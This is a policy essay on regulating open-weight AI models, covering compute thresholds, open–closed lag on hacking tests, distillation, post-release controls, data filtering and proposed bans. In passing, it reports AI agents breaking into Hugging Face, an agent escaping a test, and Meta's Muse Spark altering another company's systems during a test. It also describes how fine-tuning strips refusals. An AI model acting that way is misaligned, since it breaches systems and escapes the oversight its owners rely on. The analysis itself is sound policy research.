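Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform much larger ones. She concluded that thresholds, as governments had designed them, would probably fail to reduce risk. For governments that use thresholds anyway, she recommended adjusting them over time and combining compute with other measures.

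*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) agrees that compute is a crude measure but defends it as a first filter. A regulator can measure it cheaply, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The filter picks out a few models for closer inspection, and the results should determine what the developer has to do.

This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models well, as long as the inspection is cheap. It answers Hooker's point about small models less well, because nobody inspects a model that the filter misses. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But somebody has to notice the model first, and with an open-weight model that may happen only after the developer has published it.

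### Ways to update a rule

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission can do so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but gave less priority to work on other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 in late July.

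A faster procedure doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. Sacks's complaint is a reason to raise it, while Barnett's concern about cheaper training is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by gains in efficiency. A threshold in those units would adjust automatically, but only if people agreed on the size of the gains. Ho's range implies gains of anywhere from 8-fold to 125,000-fold over three years.

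Capability tests avoid this problem because they measure a dangerous ability directly, however little it cost to train. But a regulator still needs a way to decide which models to test, and gets the results only after the developer has built the model. Testing the newest models is also getting more expensive because they cost more to run. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. If tens of models cross the threshold, that is about one or two people per model.

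Technical standards can supply details that a law leaves out, and experts can revise them without a vote in parliament. But Europe has been slow to produce them. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and relied on a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

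A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the worked example, a threshold of 10^25 would need to expire after about two years if g were 3, and after one if g were 10. The expiry date would force a review, whereas Article 51 lets the Commission decide when one is necessary. But a useful rule could lapse because legislators were late or deadlocked. The EU finished the Omnibus only days before the deadline it was meant to postpone, and a sunset clause with the same deadline could easily have ended a rule by accident. A safer clause would make only the threshold expire and let the regulator set a new one if legislators failed to act.

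### Rules on use also age

Rules on use don't need a compute threshold, but they rest on other assumptions that go out of date. The AI Act's original proposal mostly regulated uses, and legislators had to add a chapter on models because a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose to classify. The Act's list of banned practices also proved incomplete. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the Omnibus added a ninth, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ninth ban took effect in December 2026.

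Many older laws were written for machines that people operate. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and an amendment allowing automated driving took effect only in 2022. The main US law against hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. A person who broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did would probably have committed a crime, but prosecutors would struggle to use that law against OpenAI or its staff, because nobody there appears to have intended the break-in.

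The AI Act's requirement for human oversight can be met when an employee reviews one loan refusal at a time, but is much harder to meet when an agent takes thousands of steps an hour.

Laws that define a harm tend to last longer than laws that set a compute threshold, which is why old fraud laws could cover a man who cloned a streamer's voice. Some rules on AI development can be written the same way. A duty to report an agent's escape from a test, or to protect model weights from theft, doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train the model, although lawmakers still have to specify which developers it applies to.

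## How quickly open models catch up with closed ones

Falling training costs help every developer that follows the leader. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, a developer that trains its model six months after the leader needs only about a third as much. The open–closed lag measures how quickly developers of open-weight models catch up, and it limits how much time a restriction on closed models can gain. Most recent estimates of the lag fall between two and ten months.

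### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a common method. For each open-weight model, it counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score on an index of several tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on December 1, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's score.

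The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag.

The lag also depends on which dates are used. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since late October, and using that date would cut the lag to under eight weeks. Starting the count when a closed developer first had the ability would lengthen it, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview in April, two months before it sold Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

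### Tests of hacking ability

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best evidence so far. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag in hacking by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

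AISI then had the models attack simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it was new.

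AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually gets stuck. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so real costs may differ.

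AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The testers did not tune the open models for best performance, so the results probably understate the models' abilities slightly. AISI also warned that the results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

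In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

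The agencies also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the challenges in the hardest set.

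Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already compromised.

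There were too few successes to show which model is better, but they suggest a lag of about five months, since Mythos 5 dates from June. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights, so the company could probably have released a model that was better at hacking.

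### Why estimates differ

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and testers have matched it with four different closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports the shortest lag, based on an index that combines several tests. CAISI used its own evaluations.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
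| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

None of these figures measures how far open models trail the best closed model on the same day. yaroslavvb points out that when GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of GPT-5.4. A lag of 3.4 months means that the closed model was 3.4 months old when an open model matched it, and the next open model may take more or less time to match Fable 5.

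Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

Even a single index leaves a lot of uncertainty about how far an open model trails closed ones. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an error range of 148.4 to 159.3. It would match the best closed model of the same month at the top of that range and fall below GPT-5, which was eight months older, at the bottom.

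Evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI found that it shrank for hacking between 2025 and July 2026, then said in December that it had broadly held steady. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The 17-test analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In Raschka's figures, the lag rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

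Other estimates of the lag in hacking ability are close to AISI's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months. Even a constant lag is bad for defenders, because it means that open models are gaining dangerous abilities as quickly as closed ones.

### Why followers stay close

Developers behind the frontier know that an ability is achievable, and they can often read how someone else achieved it. DeepSeek, for example, described R1's training in a public paper. Chinese laboratories also do their own research. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company attributes all the improvement to artificial practice environments and more reinforcement learning, in which a model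 practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

American companies and officials put more weight on distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the 16 million exchanges that Stout cites to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one operation, tied to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges aimed at the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Reasoning is especially useful to copy because a student model can learn from each step of a solution as well as from the answer.

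In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, naming six firms and calling distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The advisory describes resellers, known as "transfer stations", that help customers get around American companies' geographic restrictions, and software that switches to another route when a company blocks one.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, but objects to laboratories using fraudulent accounts to distil its models without permission.

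It is harder to say how much distillation has helped. The accusations include counts of accounts and exchanges, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic says that Z.ai (also called Zhipu) distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. This could be true even if all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from Z.ai's later training, because GLM-5.2 may already have had the copied abilities.

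The timing weakens the White House's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. The US export order kept Fable offline for about half of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but it must have built most of K3 without them. Moonshot could still have distilled older Claude models.

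Anthropic has since made distillation harder by restricting access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. This early estimate is the company's own and excludes any collection that Anthropic fails to detect.

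Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that laboratories can buy other people's conversations with a model. This method is particularly difficult to block because the original customer may be genuine, leaving Anthropic with no fraudulent account to find.

If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and the new defences work, the lag should grow as laboratories train models with less data from Claude. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too early to test this, because Moonshot announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic described its defences, and most of the model's training data must have been older.

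### Adaptation buffers

Toner introduced the idea of an adaptation buffer. She thinks making the most of this buffer is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading at all.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such controls also block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

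The buffer is usually longer than the lag because a new ability may appear months before the public can use the closed model, and the largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

If a government makes a developer share a new model with defenders before selling it, defenders get a head start, and the date when open models catch up may not change. If a government slows training instead, the dangerous ability appears later, which gives everyone more time to prepare. But the buffer between closed and open models may shrink, because followers keep working and have less ground to make up. It would shrink less if followers depend heavily on distillation, since slower progress at the frontier would slow them too. The value of a pause therefore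 depends partly on how much Chinese laboratories rely on American models, which is still unsettled.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best test of Toner's idea so far began in April 2026. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI later combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests and found that the model was around seven months ahead of the previous trend, mainly because it was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

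Anthropic says Glasswing has found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws. Public reports of serious flaws also rose sharply in mid-2026. Epoch AI attributes some of the rise to AI making flaws easier to find, but thinks greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed. These figures don't show how many flaws software makers have fixed or how many users have installed the fixes, which matters most to a hospital.

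Open-weight models were catching up, but in August, after the Hugging Face breach, Epoch AI found that they still lacked the hacking ability of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. By June, some observers had prematurely concluded that the restriction was pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) linked the progress of open models to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

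When open models caught up depends on the standard. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. But K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts. An attacker with the same one-in-ten chance on each of ten attempts would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once. In a real company, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

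By a stricter standard, the buffer ended on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. AISI's December tests compared that model with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 is the later model. Defenders therefore had about seven months, and the restriction was useful for most of that time.

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published them under a licence with very few conditions. The delay gave defenders time to warn people, though two weeks is rarely long enough to fix much.

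### What three or nine months allow

Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability on April 1, and trusted defenders spend a month using it to find flaws. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Assume a hospital then takes another 90 days to test and install the fix, and that replacing a machine whose maker no longer updates it takes a year from April 1. An open model would gain the same ability on July 1 if the lag is three months, or on January 1 if it is nine.

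| Step | Finished | With a three-month lag | With a nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted defenders find the flaws | May 1 | 2 months early | 8 months early |
| Software makers publish fixes | July 30 | 1 month late | 5 months early |
| The hospital installs the fixes | October 28 | 4 months late | 2 months early |
| The hospital replaces an old machine | April 1 of the next year | 9 months late | 3 months late |

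In this example, three months is enough to find flaws but not to fix them on the usual schedule. Nine months is enough to protect a hospital that keeps its software up to date. With the seven months that Mythos Preview provided, that hospital would finish installing the fixes only days before the open model arrived.

A weaker open model can make the third step more dangerous before then. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. To use the buffer well, software makers therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

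Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. That difference in speed is the best argument for giving hospitals and their suppliers access to a dangerous model before anyone can download its equivalent.

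## What can still be controlled after weights are published

Defenders lose their head start once anyone can download a model as capable as the one they have been testing. The three positions' third disagreement is about how much control remains after that. That depends on how many people run the model themselves instead of using a hosting service, and on whether developers can build in safeguards that others can't remove.

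### What the developer gives up

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban accounts, filter answers, update the model or withdraw it when other people run their own copies. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) contrasts open-weight models with hosted ones on these grounds.

Filters that screen requests and answers are the easiest safeguard to remove. Developers can publish them alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can trivially disable them. Updates also become optional. Moonshot can fix a fault in Kimi K3.1 Pro for customers of its own service, but people who downloaded the model must choose to replace their copies, and a criminal who benefits from the fault will not.

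Developers can still set legal limits on how people use published weights, though most don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence, which lets people use, change and share the files for almost any purpose.

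These policies are also hard to enforce. If a developer combines one with a permissive licence, the two conflict, and the licence often prevails. Users may never have agreed to the policy or even seen it. Weights may not qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, and that would undermine the licence too. Even with a sound contract, the developer usually can't tell when someone has broken it.

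### Who else can intervene

Other companies keep some control after the developer has lost it.

| Who | What they can do | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Refuse, label or delete a model | Anyone with a saved copy or another source |
| Cloud host | Refuse to run a model, filter requests, close accounts | Anyone who runs the model privately or uses a foreign host |
| App store | Remove an app built on the model | Anyone who uses a website or the weights themselves |
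| Business buyer | Choose tested models and demand security from suppliers | Individuals and criminals |
| Hardware owner or seller | Check who rents or buys many chips | Anyone whose model fits on an ordinary computer |

Cloud companies offer two services that give them very different amounts of control. In the first, the company hosts the model and customers send requests to it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that such hosts may offer contractual protections and established security controls, though customers have to manage a supplier and protect the data they send. In the second, the customer rents chips and installs the model. The cloud company then knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but it may not see any requests to the model.

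App stores have less influence once a model's weights are published. DeepSeek's app disappeared from South Korean app stores in February 2025 after the country's privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data. South Koreans could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it without sending the company any data.

Business buyers can protect themselves and their customers, but they are rarely the users governments worry about most. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

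These controls would matter a lot if most people used open models through hosts, but researchers have no reliable way to measure what share of people do. Casper and colleagues say it is difficult to track how far open-weight models spread and what people do with them. Download counts are a weak guide because a company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same files every day. A regulator could ask the largest hosts how much text each open model produces for their customers, but it would still have to guess at private use.

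### The hardware that a private copy needs

The size of the leading models limits private use. The memory needed to hold a model, in bytes, is its number of weights times the bits used to store each weight, divided by eight. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 1.1 trillion weights needs about 550 gigabytes, and one with 30 billion needs about 15. The table assumes servers with eight H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory.

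| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A recent laptop or high-end phone |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One high-end gaming graphics card |
| 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB | One H100 server |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Three H100 servers |

The last row is the size of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Forkast reports that its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which matches the formula at 4 bits. A working system needs somewhat more memory because it also stores the text it is processing.

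At roughly $30,000 each, the 24 chips in three servers would cost about $720,000. A university, a large company or a successful ransomware gang could afford this, but few individuals could. Renting the same chips at $3 an hour each would cost $72 an hour, but the user would have to deal with a cloud company.

A user who accepts slow answers could run K3 on cheaper hardware. The model is divided into 896 smaller networks called experts and uses only 16 of them at a time, so most of its weights are idle. Those can be stored in ordinary computer memory, which costs less than the memory on an AI chip. This could suit someone with a few questions, but it would be far too slow for running hundreds of agents.

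The hardware barrier therefore gives regulators some influence over the largest open models, because many people who want to use one will need a hosting service or rented hardware. It gives regulators little influence over smaller models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. At 100 megabits per second, K3 takes about 31 hours to download, and a 15-gigabyte model takes 20 minutes.

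Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one graphics card matched the leading models within about a year. If that continues, the size of today's leading models will only delay private use of their abilities.

A law that treated all open-weight models alike would be poorly targeted. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others, and they warn against applying the same rules to such different models.

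### Safeguards inside the weights

Fine-tuning can undo trained refusals, so a developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on the model itself to stay safe in anyone's hands. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change.

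Some models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack networks.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to train away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) described a method for building safeguards that lasted through hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to the test could defeat such methods. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them too burdensome for most people.

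Filtering a model's training data is more promising. The developer removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it and an attacker has to teach the model that material from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them on data without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods.

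The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a request or connected them to a search engine, so filtering protects best against people who don't know where to find the information. The models tested were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

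Other attempts have had mixed results. One group found that filtering made little difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for removing a whole technical field than for removing a narrow topic or changing a tendency, such as producing insults. They leave open whether it can remove an ability closely tied to useful ones, such as hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

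Kimi K3.1 Pro is an early test of that question. Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data and practice exercises while trying to preserve its general coding ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
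|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, after the cuts | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points on K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. They probably didn't remove more because exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding code, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. Knowledge of pathogens is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much further training someone would need to restore the lost ability.

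Lasting safeguards therefore look achievable for some biological knowledge but not yet for hacking. If a closed model passes a safety test because of its filters and refusals, a regulator has good reason to test an equally capable open model without them. The same test could then permit the closed model and forbid the open one, which has drawn complaints.

### What a release adds

Before publishing weights, a developer can assess how much the release would add to what people can already do, which policy researchers call the marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for this. An assessor identifies a threat, such as phishing, then works out how serious it is without the model and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse and considers how easily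 defenders could adapt. This keeps the assessor from attributing a risk to the model when people could find the same information in a library.

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared its dangerous capabilities with those of other models. Researchers at the company trained the model to be as good as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. The result was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and at most slightly better in biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

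Moonshot reasoned similarly about K3.1 Pro, saying it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test, the model scored slightly below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which it would have beaten without the cuts. By that standard, the release added nothing to the best hacking ability that people could already download. But the model scored almost 48 percentage points higher than K3, which Moonshot had published in July.

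Both comparisons are correct, and the difference between them is the main weakness of the marginal risk test. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule permitted any model that made an attack at most 10% more likely to succeed than it would be with the best model already available. Twelve successive releases could each obey the rule and together more than triple the chance of success, since 1.1^12 is about 3.1. Each developer would have contributed only a small part of the increase. Özcan writes in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that unless governments and companies make substantial progress on common standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public."

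A regulator could instead measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the models available on January 1, 2026. This would capture the total increase in what people can do since that date. Eventually, though, a rule based on it would forbid a company from publishing a model no better than a dozen others that anyone could download, which would hurt the company and protect almost nobody. The moving baseline is more useful for deciding about a single release, and the fixed one for deciding how much to spend on defences.

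### Releasing in stages

Developers can learn more about a model's risks by opening access gradually. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release because partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans before taking a step it can't reverse. Özcan and colleagues would require evidence that the model is safe enough before each increase in openness.

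Moonshot recently offered K3 through its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for 12. Both periods, like Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3, were far shorter than the 90 days usually allowed for fixing a flaw.

A law could require developers to wait at least 90 days between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. In the earlier example with a three-month lag, this would move the open model's arrival from July 1 to September 29. Software makers would then finish two months early instead of one month late, and the hospital would be one month late instead of four. This assumes that every developer of a comparable open model, including foreign ones, observes the delay.

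A trial period can also give false reassurance, because while the model is available only as a service, the developer's filters and account checks discourage the people most likely to misuse it. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend testing models as an attacker might modify them, which is roughly what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A regulator could require such a test before the last stage.

### Duties for repositories and hosts

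Repositories could require better documentation with little effort. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 models they examined had a model card, a page describing the model, but many cards gave only vague warnings about harmful content, with no details of how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed. Popular models were no better documented than others. The researchers propose a standard safety card listing which other models influenced the model, where its safety training came from, and how it performed in tests.

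If repositories refused files without such a card, businesses could choose models more carefully and investigators could trace where an altered version came from, although criminals would ignore the card.

Requiring repositories to test models themselves would be far more expensive. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. At one hour per model, testing them all would take 100 experts a year. A more practical rule would require tests only for the few largest models and any altered version that someone reports as dangerous.

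Legal liability could push distributors to do more. After Kimi K3 came out, the Trump administration reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Hosts would probably drop every Chinese model, since they earn little from each one and could not predict what they might have to pay. The order would also not cover dangerous American models.

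A narrower rule would make a host liable only if it kept offering a model after an official notice that the model had failed a safety test. The Take It Down Act's removal rule for intimate images works in much the same way. Courts could apply a rule based on notice more easily than one based on the harm a model causes, because it is much simpler to prove that a company ignored a notice than to establish who is responsible for a harm. Open models often pass between many parties in several countries, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it hard to determine who is accountable.

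### What a ban would have to cover

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. Legislators would first have to decide which acts to forbid.

A ban on publishing would bind only developers in the country. A ban on hosting would bind repositories and cloud companies, which are few enough to inspect. A ban on business use would affect companies that already keep records and fear fines, but not the criminals Amodei has in mind. To stop private use, a government would have to ban possession and have police search people's computers for files that fit on an ordinary hard drive. In the United States, any of these bans could face a constitutional challenge, although Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count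 as speech.

The law would also have to define the forbidden models. If it defined them by nationality, legislators would have to decide how much change makes a model American, because American companies fine-tune Chinese models and sell the results under their own names. Matching files against a list of banned ones would catch only exact copies, because changing even one weight produces a different file. Inspectors would need a way to recognise models derived from a banned one, which Casper and colleagues list among the unsolved technical problems.

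In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes a ban on open models based on test results. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers a general ban a terrible idea, but he objects that the US government's review of new models apparently excludes open ones. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's internal systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt that version from the same checks.

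Under his proposal, repositories and cloud companies could not offer a model that had failed its assessment, whichever country it came from. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) similarly suggests requiring models to pass tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of control before they can enter the American market.

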